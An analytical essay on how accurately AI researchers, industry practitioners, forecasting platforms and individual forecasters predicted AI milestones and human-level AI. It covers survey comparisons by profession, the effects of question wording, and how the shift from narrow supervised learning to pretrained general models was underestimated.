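Some of the late milestones may be poor evidence of what AI can do. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, point out that academic groups with modest computing budgets had won the Angry Birds competition in most years, and that perhaps no large lab had tried. Scorers also disagree about which milestones have been met. Zhang's team says that in March 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 met the milestone of beating professional testers at every Atari game. Alexander and Levermore both marked it as unmet three years later.

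### Was the 2016 accuracy luck?

Alexander counted six milestones that were ahead of the forecasts as of mid-2023 and six that were behind, and at first found the accuracy "mind-boggling". He changed his mind after looking at a second survey, from the summer of 2022, in which Grace's team put the same questions to a new group of researchers. This group did much worse. They expected AI to be able to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although a program called Pluribus had beaten top professionals in 2019. Three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT met five more of the milestones, in the judges' opinion. The respondents' median forecasts had put those five between four and ten years away.

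Alexander's explanation is that people pick a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem and give the same number whenever they are asked. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical milestone date moved three years later, half the six years it would have moved if respondents had kept giving the same number. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues likewise found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 15 of 18 milestone forecasts had moved later since 2016. If "about seven years" was simply the normal answer for a medium-hard problem, it was luck that language models arrived when the 2016 respondents predicted.

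This is probably too harsh on the respondents. When Levermore shuffled the 2016 dates at random among the milestones, the Brier score worsened from 0.21 to 0.31. So the respondents had some idea of which tasks would come first, at least over the first six and a half years. But they had no sense that the hardest intellectual tasks might come soon after the easy ones.

### What changed in 2019

Zhang's team ran its survey mostly in September and October 2019, a few months after OpenAI announced GPT-2. The forecast for when AI would write a *New York Times* bestselling novel moved 25 years closer, from 2059 in the 2016 survey to 2034. The team suggests this change may reflect progress in language models built on the transformer. The 2016 paper gives 2049 rather than 2059 because Zhang's team re-averaged the old answers with a new method to make the two surveys comparable, which made some of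 the old dates much later.

The Putnam forecast moved even more, by 29 years, and the one for publishable theorems moved by 12. Of the 18 milestones in both surveys, 13 came closer. The real shift was probably larger, because the 2019 question asked when someone would achieve the task and make it public, whereas the 2016 question asked only when a lab could do it. But only about 20 to 50 people answered each question, and statistical tests of the overall change gave mixed results.

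Among the 22 people who had to name a year for the Putnam, the median answer was 12.5 years away, or about 2032. That is still late, but by six years rather than 25. Researchers could evidently change their minds about particular tasks before GPT-3.

The 50% date for HLMI barely changed. It was 2060 in the new survey, against 2058 for the 2016 answers under the same method, even though the new definition was easier to meet. Zhang's team also found no significant relationship between when a person expected milestones, such as a machine winning the Putnam, and when the same person expected HLMI. Many respondents seem not to have worked out the HLMI date from intermediate steps, which makes it weak evidence of what they knew about the technology.

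### Martin Ford's interviews

Famous researchers gave even later dates. For *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), the writer Martin Ford interviewed 23 prominent people in AI, including Ng, Brooks and Hassabis, and asked for the year by which AGI would have a 50% chance of existing. The average among the 18 who gave a year was 2099.

Only two of the 18 let Ford publish their names with their dates. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had long forecast AGI from trends in computing, gave the earliest date, 2029, and Brooks gave the latest, 2200. Four of the 18 dates fall before 2050, and half are in the 2090s or later.

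Ford chose the interviewees, so we can learn little about the field as a whole from their average, and one or two answers of "in 150 years" can shift it by a decade. The interviewees spoke about AI in public all the time, yet most answered anonymously because they did not want to be held to a year. Brooks publicly gave 2200, which again made his forecast much easier to check than the others, although probably no one alive in 2018 will live long enough to do so.

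### Metaculus before and after GPT-3

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts. It scores users as questions resolve and gives more weight to forecasts from those with good records. On 18 January 2020, it opened the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*.

The word "weakly" is fair, because a system could meet all the requirements and still be useless at most jobs. A single system has to pass a conversational Turing test, work out what the pronouns refer to in ambiguous sentences, beat three-quarters of American students on the mathematics section of the SAT, learn to play the old Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, and be able to explain its answers. It could also fail for a trivial reason, such as nobody having trained it to play the game. The resulting dates therefore aren't comparable with the 2061 date from the 2016 survey, which asked a different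 question.

The median Metaculus forecast for human-like AI was around 2050 when the question was new, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. Alexander puts the starting median at 2055. After GPT-3 appeared in mid-2020, the median fell to 2033, then rose again by about 15 years. It fell sharply in April 2022, when Google published a paper on PaLM, a larger language model similar to GPT-3. In 2023 it reached January 2026, and by November 2025 it had moved out to November 2027.

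Alexander thought in 2023 that the forecasters had overreacted to GPT-3. From late 2026, their first reaction looks right, and the mistake was reversing it. PaLM showed, without any major new idea, that making the model bigger still worked, which GPT-3 had already given people reason to expect. One user explained the second change of mind by saying, "Even though these results were predictable, they still remove uncertainty." That is reasonable, but removing a little uncertainty should not shorten a forecast by about ten years.

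Some of the movement probably came from a change in who was forecasting. The Decoder reports that the number of respondents grew from about 20 to 747, and people drawn in by exciting news may differ from the earlier forecasters. Even so, the site's users responded to GPT-3 within months. In the surveys of conference authors by Grace's team, the HLMI date was almost the same in 2022 as in 2016 and moved substantially only in 2023, to 2047.

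### People who expected it sooner

Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind, gave one of the earliest dates. In a 2011 interview, he put the chance of human-level machine intelligence at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, and he was still giving 2028 in 2023. He expected computing power and data to keep growing exponentially, which would reward any learning method that could use both. Whether he was right depends on the next two years and on how human-level intelligence is defined, but his reasoning describes quite well how general models came about.

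When OpenAI's founders announced the organization in December 2015, they wrote that it was hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach, which left no forecast to check. By late 2018 Ilya Sutskever, one of the founders and then chief scientist, was telling audiences to treat AGI in the near term as a serious possibility. He based this on the previous six years, in which neural networks had kept improving as researchers gave them more computing power. He did not name a year, but OpenAI was spending its money as if it expected the trend to continue.

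In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, estimated at least a 10% chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It had asked technical advisers to list the main unsolved problems in AI. The list did not seem especially long to the foundation, which thought deep learning and a few breakthroughs of similar importance might solve most of the problems on it. One of the advisers was Dario Amodei, who later led the work on GPT-3 at OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. The foundation acknowledged that the advisers were close friends of its staff and not a representative sample. It also considered Ng's remark about Mars but could find no systematic argument behind it.

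Under Zhang's method, the 2016 survey implies a 14% chance of HLMI by 2035. HLMI is in most respects a stricter standard than the one Open Philanthropy used, so ordinary researchers and the foundation roughly agreed about the chance of enormous change within two decades. But the foundation treated its 10% estimate as a reason to spend money.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, who followed the labs' papers closely from outside, published *The Scaling Hypothesis* in 2020, shortly after OpenAI described GPT-3. Branwen argued that once researchers have an architecture that scales, training ever larger networks on ever more data will produce more sophisticated behaviour without anyone designing it. The main evidence was GPT-3, which had picked up abilities its developers had not trained it for and whose performance showed no sign of levelling off. The essay was more an argument than a dated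 forecast, but it would have been wrong if GPT-3's successors had been only slightly better at imitating web pages.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy turned similar reasoning into a calculation. Cotra started with estimates of the computing power of a human brain, then estimated how much more it would take to train a system of that size. Cotra then projected how fast computing would get cheaper and how much more people would be willing to spend on it. Such a system becomes possible roughly in the year when people can afford more computing than the training requires. After weighting several versions of the estimate, Cotra got a median of 2052.

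Cotra discussed at length the objection that a big enough computer does not make a mind, and argued that computing power would still be the main constraint. Two years later she moved her median to 2040, partly because language models had impressed her more than she expected and partly because she had overestimated the cost of computing in 2020. So even a forecaster who studied the right trend probably set her first date too late. That date was only nine years earlier than the 2016 survey's. The advantage of her method is that anyone could see which number was wrong and correct it.

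This selection of forecasters also reflects hindsight. Enthusiasts have been predicting human-level AI since the 1960s, and the selection omits those who expected it by 2000 or 2020 because they were wrong. People who run AI labs have an interest in believing that their work will succeed soon. Legg and Branwen deserve credit mainly because they correctly identified what would drive progress.

### Researchers and product builders compared

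Most researchers also predicted dates that were too late, and their errors on reasoning and creativity look very much like those of the experts McKinsey consulted in 2017. McKinsey's dates for both were in the 2040s, and Grace's respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel in 2049 and earn a top Putnam score in 2050. The standards differ, since a good Putnam score is far beyond the median worker, but both groups expected this kind of ability around the middle of the century.

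The researchers did better on language. They expected machines to answer open-ended factual questions from the internet by about 2026, and Alexander and Levermore agree that machines could do so by early 2023. McKinsey's date for machines understanding language as well as the median person was 2055. Some of that difference must come from the wording of the questions, because finding an answer online is a narrower task than understanding language. The difference still suggests that people who read the research papers had a better idea of what the next few years would bring.

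The people who came closest to predicting general capabilities mostly either trained large models or studied trends in computing and performance. Judging by Ford's interviews, being a researcher, even an eminent one, was not enough. But this group was small, and its members may have held their beliefs before they took their jobs. Someone who thought in 2016 that large networks would keep improving had more reason to join OpenAI or DeepMind than someone who didn't.

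## Did a forecaster's job make a difference?

Most of the people who came close to predicting general models either trained large networks or studied trends in computing, but such people are easy to pick out afterwards. Surveys that recorded each respondent's job give a fairer comparison, because nobody chose the respondents for having been right. If building products made people underestimate AI, respondents from industry should have given later dates than academics who answered the same question at the same time.

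### Academics and industry authors in 2019

Zhang and colleagues collected usable HLMI forecasts from 289 conference authors. In their survey, HLMI meant machines that could collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. They then used regressions, which estimate the effect of one factor while holding others fixed, to see what predicted how many years each person thought it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI.

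The regressions used the logarithm of that number, so the coefficients translate into ratios. The coefficient for working in academia was 0.087, which means academics put HLMI about 9% further away (e^0.087 ≈ 1.09) than industry authors with similar citation counts and familiarity with AI safety. The standard error was 0.174, so the 95% interval ran from 22% nearer to 53% further away. When the team also controlled for age, gender, region and the wording of the question, the estimate rose to 19% further away, and the interval still included zero.

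There is no sign that industry authors gave later dates than academics, and the estimate puts their dates slightly earlier. But the interval is wide enough that industry authors could have put HLMI up to 29% further away than academics did, which is about 12 years on a forecast of 2060. A survey of this size would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap only if the true gap were around 60% or more. The result is evidence against a large effect of working in industry, but it gives little evidence about a small one.

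### Engineers and executives in 2018

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) divided jobs more finely. It surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and got 164 completed replies. It left out seven people in jobs such as sales and journalism and sorted the other 157 into students, academics, researchers, engineers, executives and founders. The engineers and executives are probably as close as any of these surveys gets to people who build and manage products.

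The team asked when AI would be able to do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks people are paid to do, at least as well as a typical person. For 90% and 99%, respondents gave one date for AI systems taken together and another for a single "broadly capable" system. The team avoided the terms AGI and HLMI.

The table below covers the forecasts for a single system and gives the regression coefficients as percentages. It compares people in each job with founders, who were apparently the baseline in the regression, and people at a conference on human-level AI with those at the other two conferences. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if there were no real difference between the groups.

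| Group | Time until one system can do 90% of tasks | Time until one system can do 99% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 37% longer (p = 0.42) | 8% shorter (p = 0.84) |
| Researchers | 47% longer (p = 0.30) | 9% shorter (p = 0.82) |
| Engineers | 68% longer (p = 0.19) | 10% shorter (p = 0.81) |
| Executives | 71% longer (p = 0.22) | 26% longer (p = 0.64) |
| Human-level AI conference | 50% shorter (p < 0.001) | 54% shorter (p < 0.001) |

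None of the gaps between jobs is clearly different from zero. For the 90% system, engineers forecast times about 23% longer than academics did, as one would expect if practical work made people pessimistic. For the 99% system, their times were 2% shorter. The paper does not test engineers against academics directly, and such a test would probably have shown little with so few people in each job.

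Occupation came closest to having an effect in the easiest scenario, in which AI manages half of all tasks. Researchers expected this to take about twice as long as founders expected (p = 0.07). With five jobs and five scenarios, one or two results like this would probably occur by chance.

Job, region, conference and gender together explained only 16% of the variation in forecasts for the 90% system and 8% for the 99% system. Two engineers picked at random would probably have disagreed about as much as an engineer and a professor.

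The survey's median respondent expected AI systems to be able to do 90% of tasks collectively in 25 years, but expected a single system to take 32.5 years. The single-system date couldn't sensibly be earlier, because one system that could do all those tasks would satisfy both questions. But a 7.5-year gap suggests that people at research conferences shared product builders' assumption that a collection of specialized tools would get there first.

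### People who chose to work on AGI

People who attended the human-level AI conference expected a broadly capable system in roughly half the time that others did, a far larger difference than any job made. Attendees were also more certain. For the 90% system, the gap between their 10% and 90% dates was about half as wide as other people's.

Other comparisons show the same split. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* sorted public predictions made since 2000 by the speaker's field. The median date for human-level AI was 2033 among people working on AGI, 2051 among other AI researchers, 2031 among futurists, and 2101 among everyone else. People chose to make these predictions, over at least 12 years, so the dates are less comparable than survey answers.

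In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts to rate their agreement with various statements from 1 to 5. Field defined AGI as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. For "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", academics averaged 3.18 and people in industry 2.93. For the claim that existing machine learning methods can produce AGI, the averages were 2.40 and 2.29. Safety researchers stood out, averaging 1.86 and 3.57. Only 18 respondents worked in industry and ten in safety, and most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship programme, so the exact gaps mean little. But academics and industry staff again look alike, even on whether current methods are enough, where one might expect daily work with those methods to matter.

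AI Impacts suggests that such gaps may arise because some groups know more, or because people who are already optimistic about a field choose to enter it. The second explanation could account for all three results even if nobody learned anything from their work.

The 2018 conference gives some reason to doubt that its attendees knew more than the engineers. It combined the annual AGI conference with meetings on biologically inspired designs and on joining neural networks to symbolic reasoning. None of these was mainly about training one very large network on text. Some attendees may have predicted the date more accurately than the engineers without better understanding how general models would come about.

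The number of AGI enthusiasts in a sample can also shift its median. In a survey from 2012 and 2013 by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, the largest group of respondents came from an AGI conference, and the overall median for HLMI was 2040. In *Expert and Non-expert Opinion About Technological Unemployment*, Walsh suspected that these respondents had made the median too early and put the same question to other AI experts in 2017. Their median was 2061.

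### Roboticists and readers of a poker story

Walsh's survey compared 200 authors from AI conferences with 101 robotics experts and 548 readers of a news website. It used the older, easier definition of HLMI, which covers most professions rather than all.

The roboticists' median date was 2065, only four years later than the AI experts', even though roboticists work with machines that have to grip and move things, where progress has been slow. This small gap is itself uncertain, because respondents picked from a list of dates that jumped from 2050 to 2075, and Walsh calculated the medians by interpolating between the listed dates. For a 10% chance of HLMI, the roboticists' median date was earlier than the AI experts', at 2033 against 2035.

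The non-experts had clicked through from an article about a program that beat professional poker players. Their median forecast was 2039, more than two decades earlier than that of either expert group. They were also more likely to think that particular jobs were at risk. For instance, 39% thought economists' work was likely to be automated within two decades, compared with 12% of the experts.

Other surveys don't support the conclusion that technical knowledge makes people too cautious. In AI Impacts' collection, people outside AI who weren't futurists gave the latest dates. Walsh's readers were young, well educated and interested enough in AI to finish a questionnaire about it, so they may not represent the public at large.

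### The LEAP panel

The largest recent comparison of professions comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes the first three rounds. The panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy experts, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Experts receive about $2,000 a year for answering monthly questions, with rewards tied to accuracy. They spent a median of 44 minutes on each round, so their answers probably reflect more thought than answers to the one-off surveys.

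Murphy's team compared each of the six possible pairs of the four expert groups on 68 forecasts where it was clear whether a higher or lower answer meant faster AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20. The excess isn't strong evidence of real disagreement, because many of the comparisons involve the same people answering about the same subject for different years. The team concluded that the professions largely expected similar futures, but warned that tests on these smaller groups can miss real differences.

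The gaps between experts and other people were bigger. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts, the reverse of what Walsh found. Superforecasters also tended to expect slightly less progress than experts did. They thought driverless vehicles would make 8% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median expert said 20%.

However, experts and superforecasters nearly agree on the longest-range question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median dates for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming that it arrives this century. To count as AGI, a commercial system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.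 Strictly speaking, the panel was forecasting when most of its members would agree that such a system exists.

Different professions can agree and all be wrong. In 2025 the median LEAP expert expected AI to score 75% on the easier tiers of FrontierMath by 2030, but GPT-6 Astra scored much higher than that on the hardest tier in 2026. LEAP began more than two years after ChatGPT's release, when everyone on the panel had seen a general model, so product builders and academics could have disagreed in 2016 and converged since.

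### The missing product builders

These surveys also share the 2016 survey's main weakness, which is that "industry" mostly means people who do or publish research. Zhang's team wrote to conference authors, Walsh's experts were conference authors and fellows of an engineering society, and Gruetzemacher's team approached people at research conferences. LEAP found its industry experts through their contributions to frontier models or their jobs at heavily funded AI companies. The 59% of the industry group with available citation data had a median of 9,100 citations, compared with 7,100 for the computer scientists, most of whom were professors.

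If product work biases people, the effect could well be strongest among those who do nothing else, and nobody has measured their forecasts.

Staff of the top AI labs were also less likely to reply to LEAP, making up 18% of the people invited but only 8% of those who replied. Murphy's team adjusted the headline results for this but not the significance tests, so LEAP doesn't show much about these employees either.

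The surveys are more relevant to Ng and Brooks, who made the famous statements. Both had long research careers before or alongside their companies, so they resemble the "industry" respondents more than they resemble an ordinary product engineer. Brooks also took part in a survey that Walsh describes. In March 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked fellows of the main American AI society when they expected superintelligence, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. The 80 who replied included Brooks, Peter Norvig and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. None chose "in the next 10 years", 67.5% said more than 25 years, and 25% said never. Superintelligence is a higher bar than AGI, but Brooks's doubts were evidently not unusual among eminent researchers.

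### Forty years or ninety

The wording of the question affected forecasts much more clearly than the respondent's job did. In 2016, Grace and colleagues approached human-level AI through three kinds of question. They asked some researchers directly about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), asked others about a series of occupations first, and asked about recent progress in each person's own subfield.

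The median answer to the direct question was 40 years for an even chance of HLMI, according to AI Impacts. Researchers who had first considered particular occupations put the full automation of labour 90 years away. (The better-known figures of 45 and 122 years come from averaging probability curves.) The second estimate should not be later than the first, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job. When the team instead asked for the probability within 20 years, the median was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation.

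The forecasts for individual occupations suggest how this happened. Researchers put the automation of truck driving 10 years away, retail sales 13.5, surgery 30 and AI research 50. They put an existing occupation likely to be among the last automated at 100 years. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a late date for all jobs. People asked only the direct question may never think of that job, which would explain why they expected machines that can do everything ten years earlier than the others expected machines that can do AI research.

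A list of jobs doesn't always have this effect. Walsh's respondents classified 70 occupations before they reached the question about HLMI, yet the experts' dates were only 44 to 48 years away. However, they only had to say whether each job was at risk within two decades, so they never had to imagine how long the last one would take to automate. Walsh also required machines to do most professions rather than all.

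A smaller change of wording also matters. When the 2016 survey asked for the year with a 50% chance of HLMI, the median was 40 years away, but when it asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years, the median was 30%. In Zhang's survey, people who named years for given probabilities put HLMI about 43% nearer than people who gave probabilities for fixed years. (The paper says 57%, apparently reading the coefficient of −0.570 directly as a percentage.)

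None of the significant results in the regressions by Zhang's team remains significant after Holm's correction, a stricter standard for studies that test many factors at once, and the team asks anyone citing the regressions to say so. The 43% is therefore shaky on its own. The effect is more convincing because it had already appeared in 2016, including in tests on online workers, and Grace and colleagues found it again in their later, larger survey. They do not know which wording gives more accurate forecasts.

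The wording may even affect whether opinion seems to have changed. Zhang's team resurveyed people who had answered in 2016 and matched 49 of them to their earlier forecasts. Their combined date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, but the shift was not statistically significant overall. The change was significant on one test among those who gave probabilities for fixed years (p = 0.03), but those who named years showed little sign of a change (p = 0.86).

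In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, the economist argues that people shouldn't believe AI researchers who give 50-year timescales, partly because rephrasing the question changes the answer and partly because people are overconfident about things that are abstract and far away. This seems right for predictions of an exact year.

### How far has your own field come?

Hanson, who worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993, proposed a question that experts might be better able to answer. As Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, explained in 2012, the idea is to ask people with 20 years in a subfield how much of the distance to human-level ability the subfield has covered in that time. If it has covered a fraction *f* of the distance in *T* years and continues at the same rate, the time left is:

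Years remaining = *T* / *f* − *T*

Hanson estimated 5% to 10% for work on probability, and a few colleagues roughly agreed. The formula gives 180 more years at 10% and 380 at 5%. He concluded that there was probably at least a century to go, "and maybe a great many centuries".

Over the next five years, Hanson put the question to specialists he met. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for reasoning by analogy, and Aaron Dollar said less than 1% for robotic grasping. In 2013 Claire Cardie said 20% for natural language processing, implying human-level performance in about 2093. In 2016 Henry Kautz said 10% for language, implying a date near 2196, although he also saw noticeable acceleration in the previous five years. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolated about 15 such answers and got a median of 372 years from 2020.

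Hanson's method has some strengths. People answer from work they have seen for themselves and don't have to imagine AGI. They also judge each field as people defined it 20 years earlier, so nobody can redefine it around whatever has since gone well. A very slow rate of progress still looks plausible for robotic hands. The method failed badly for language, since GPT-3 appeared four years after Kautz's answer.

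The calculation failed mainly because it assumes a constant rate of progress, although Kautz and several others had noticed an acceleration. It also doesn't account for methods from outside the subfield. An expert in analogies or translation could have described the past 20 years of their subfield perfectly and still have missed what pretraining would do to it, because most of the relevant work was happening elsewhere.

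The 2016 survey included a version of Hanson's question, and AI Impacts extrapolated 107 of those answers as well. The median was 36 years from 2020, or 2056, which matches the median answer to the direct HLMI question. But the estimates were much longer for people with more experience. Answers from people with less than ten years in their subfield implied 24 more years, compared with 86 for those with at least ten years and 142 for the eight people with at least 20.

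Part of this may be arithmetic. Suppose a subfield has covered a fifth of the distance, all of it in the past four years. Someone who joined four years ago would calculate 16 more years, while a 20-year veteran who agreed on every fact would calculate 80. AI Impacts also suggests that newcomers may overrate recent progress.

Experience does not seem to have had the same effect on direct forecasts. Seniority made no clear difference to HLMI dates in 2016, and years since first degree had no significant effect in Zhang's survey either. Veterans gave answers about their own subfields that implied much later dates, but they don't seem to have used those answers when forecasting HLMI.

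People who named a narrow subfield, such as robotics, gave answers implying that it would take 44 more years to reach human level. For people who named machine learning or deep learning as a whole, the figure was 32. AI Impacts points out that this is the opposite of what we should expect, because the whole field could hardly reach human level before its parts. The difference is small and may be noise, but it is the closest these surveys come to showing that a narrow speciality makes AI look further away. The pattern applies to academics as much as to people in industry.

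Thinking task by task can be sound when forecasting HLMI. HLMI requires machines to do everything, so its date depends on the last task they master, and a forecaster who overlooks surgery or laundry will be too optimistic. The 90-year answer may yet prove more accurate than the 40-year one. General capabilities, however, require only one model that can do many tasks, even if it can't do the hardest. If a single advance makes hundreds of tasks possible, a forecaster who adds up the time each one needs will predict general capabilities far too late.

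## One labelled dataset per task

Product builders had a practical reason to think about AI one task at a time, because their method required a separate labelled dataset for each task. Most of what they said about the method was true. The simplest explanation for why they expected general capabilities to arrive later than they did is that they assumed each new task would continue to need its own dataset.

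### Sorting cucumbers in 2016

*How a Japanese cucumber farmer is using deep learning and TensorFlow* (Sato, 2016) describes how Makoto Koike, who used to design computer systems for the Japanese car industry, built a machine to sort cucumbers while helping out on his parents' farm. His mother had been sorting the crop by hand into nine grades, for up to eight hours a day at the peak of the harvest.

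To get labelled examples, Koike spent about three months taking 7,000 pictures of cucumbers his mother had sorted, using her grades as the labels. He then adapted some of Google's free sample code and trained a neural network on a desktop PC, which took two to three days even after he had shrunk the pictures to 80 by 80 pixels. The network graded more than 95% of cucumbers correctly on test images, but after the sorter went into use in July 2016, its accuracy was about 70%. Koike suspected that 7,000 pictures were too few. At that resolution the network also couldn't detect colour, scratches or prickles, although vivid colour and plenty of prickles help make a cucumber premium.

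Koike would have had to take new pictures to sort tomatoes. He might have needed a new set even for a neighbour's cucumbers, because each Japanese farm has its own grading standard. The code was much easier to reuse, since he had started from a sample that Google wrote for recognizing handwritten digits.

Companies went through the same steps, usually more slowly. In *The Near Future of AI*, Ng (2023) described building a system that decides whether a restaurant review is positive. Collecting the data might take a month, training the model a few months and deploying it a few more, for a realistic total of six to 12 months. He pointed out in his course *AI For Everyone* that someone who works on one new AI project a year needs three years to see three examples. Many practitioners who judged what AI could do in 2018 must have been generalizing from a handful of projects that had each taken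 most of a year.

### The one-second rule

Executives often asked Ng what AI could do. In *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now*, Ng (2016) offered them the rule of thumb that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it "either now or in the near future". His examples included spotting suspicious behaviour on security video and finding abusive posts.

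The rule described supervised learning, in which software takes an input A, such as a photo, and quickly produces a simple response B, such as a tag. Ng wrote this as A→B. He acknowledged that a photo tagger needed tens to hundreds of thousands of labelled pictures, and that a speech recognizer needed tens of thousands of hours of transcribed audio.

The rule was good advice for choosing a project in 2016. It fit Facebook's photo tagger and most of the products that companies were then selling. But it had exceptions even among quick tasks, such as reading a cyclist's hand signal, an example from Ng's course. A driver usually understands the signal at a glance, but Ng thought it very difficult for AI to read such gestures accurately enough for safe driving, because people gesture in so many ways.

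Ng often said that supervised learning produced almost all the economic value of AI. In an interview published by Landing AI, a company he founded, he put the recent share at 99%. This was an estimate, but probably about right, because software that predicts which adverts people will click on was so lucrative. In October 2023, after ChatGPT's release, Ng said that supervised learning was worth more than $100 billion a year to Google alone, and that generative AI was still worth much less.

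By then GPT-4 was writing essays and computer programs. Revenue reflects what companies have already learned to sell, so it is a poor guide to what a newer method can do. Someone who judged the prospects of general models by their market share would have noticed them several years late.

Strictly speaking, the one-second rule meant only that AI could do quick tasks, not that it couldn't do slow ones. But Ng also came to use it in reverse, to judge what AI couldn't do. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Andrew Ng's AI For Everyone* (2019) reviewed his course on 7 March, three weeks after OpenAI announced GPT-2. In the course, Ng contrasts one-second tasks with writing a 50-page market report, which he thought no team in the world knew how to make an AI system do. By the same reasoning, AI couldn't write a history essay, a working program or a mathematical proof either.

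Ng's most detailed example was an email from a customer who wanted to return a toy that had arrived two days late for a niece's birthday. AI could recognize this as a refund request and forward it to the right department, but it could not write a sympathetic reply of two or three paragraphs. Ng said that a system trained on 1,000 examples of emails and replies might answer everything with "Thank you for your email", or produce gibberish. He didn't know whether even 100,000 examples would be enough.

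Ng was right about the AI of the time. But he judged the difficulty of answering customers' emails by how many labelled examples it would take, and that turned out to be a poor guide to how soon machines would do it. In *What AI can not do*, a thread on the forum of his teaching company, a learner later remarked that ChatGPT could answer such emails, though it sometimes made errors.

### Thirty-five tasks

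Some invented numbers show why the method mattered so much. Suppose a narrow system costs $300,000 per task, mostly for data and engineers' time. A general model costs $10 million to train once, plus $10,000 per task for writing instructions and checking the results. For *n* tasks, the general model is cheaper when:

10,000,000 + 10,000*n* < 300,000*n*

This is true from 35 tasks upwards.

| Number of tasks | Separate narrow systems | One general model |
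|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300,000 | $10.01 million |
| 35 | $10.5 million | $10.35 million |
| 1,000 | $300 million | $20 million |
| 10,000 | $3 billion | $110 million |

A company that needs one task done would be foolish to train a general model, and most product teams had only one task or a few. Training one can make sense for a company that can sell the same model to thousands of customers. Those customers don't have to pay the $10 million themselves, so the general model can be cheaper for them from the first task.

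The result depends much more on the cost per task than on the cost of training. Training runs later became far more expensive, but even at a training cost of $100 million, the general model would be cheaper for 345 or more tasks. If each new task still cost $300,000, however, the general model would never be cheaper. Before GPT-3, developers were somewhere between these two cases. They could already pretrain a language model, but "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" reports that they usually still had to tune it on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each task.

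To someone using the narrow method, general capabilities look like thousands of separate projects. If 10,000 tasks each take a team a year, 100 teams will need a century. That person can expect general capabilities to take a hundred years while being optimistic about every project.

No practitioner quoted here is on record as having made this calculation, and Ng's stated reasoning was somewhat different. In the course he called narrow systems "one trick ponies" and said he saw almost no progress towards AGI, which he thought might be decades, hundreds of years or even thousands of years away. He thought AGI would require technological breakthroughs, so he didn't expect narrow systems to add up to it.

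That is a better argument than adding up projects, but it doesn't support such a long wait. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, Ng wrote that his group was excited about learning from unlabelled data, that everyone hoped for a breakthrough, and that nobody could predict when one would come. A breakthrough that nobody can predict might come in three years. Ng also knew from experience that a network could learn something without labels, though this approach hadn't yet produced much that anyone could sell. His system at Google had learned to recognise cats from millions of online images, according to The Ringer's *Talking AI Disruption With the Man Who Built Google's 'Brain'* (2017).

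### What pretraining changed

OpenAI's researchers also concluded that nobody could reach general capabilities one dataset at a time, but they took this as a reason to change the method. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the technical paper on GPT-2, described existing systems as "narrow experts" rather than "competent generalists". The two most ambitious attempts to train one language system on many tasks had used 10 and 17 combinations of a dataset and a training goal. Systems typically need hundreds to thousands of examples to generalize well. If each combination counts as one example, a generalist might need hundreds or thousands of combinations, and the researchers thought that creating so many would be very difficult.

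OpenAI's alternative was to look for tasks that people had already demonstrated in ordinary writing. GPT-2's training text came from about eight million web pages, one of which quotes a man who hates the word "perfume" and adds, "It's somewhat better in French: 'parfum.'" A model trained to predict the next word will do better on this sentence if it has learned the French for "perfume", even though nobody labelled the sentence as a translation exercise. Similarly, pages on which someone asks a question and someone else answers it provide unlabelled examples of question answering.

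The paper also puts the idea in terms of probability. A narrow system estimates how likely each output is, given the input:

*p*(output | input)

A general system must also take account of which task it is doing:

*p*(output | input, task)

People can write a task, its input and its output as one piece of text, such as an instruction to translate into French, followed by an English sentence and its French translation. A model that learns to predict each word from the words before it also learns to predict the translation. In principle, good enough text prediction includes good translation, but the team's early experiments showed that models learned tasks much more slowly this way than from labelled examples.

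Ng's A→B formula still describes language model training quite well. A is the text so far, B is the next word, and the text supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label anything. Training on next words also suggests why the one-second rule was a poor guide to slow tasks. An essay takes a person hours, but a language model writes it as a long series of quick predictions.

GPT-2 showed only early signs of general capability. On CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, it matched or beat three of four reference systems without using the test's roughly 127,000 training examples. On a set of factual questions, it got about 4% right. Its developers at OpenAI still expected more data and computing power to improve such results, because predicting text in general includes these tasks.

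### What GPT-3 could and couldn't do

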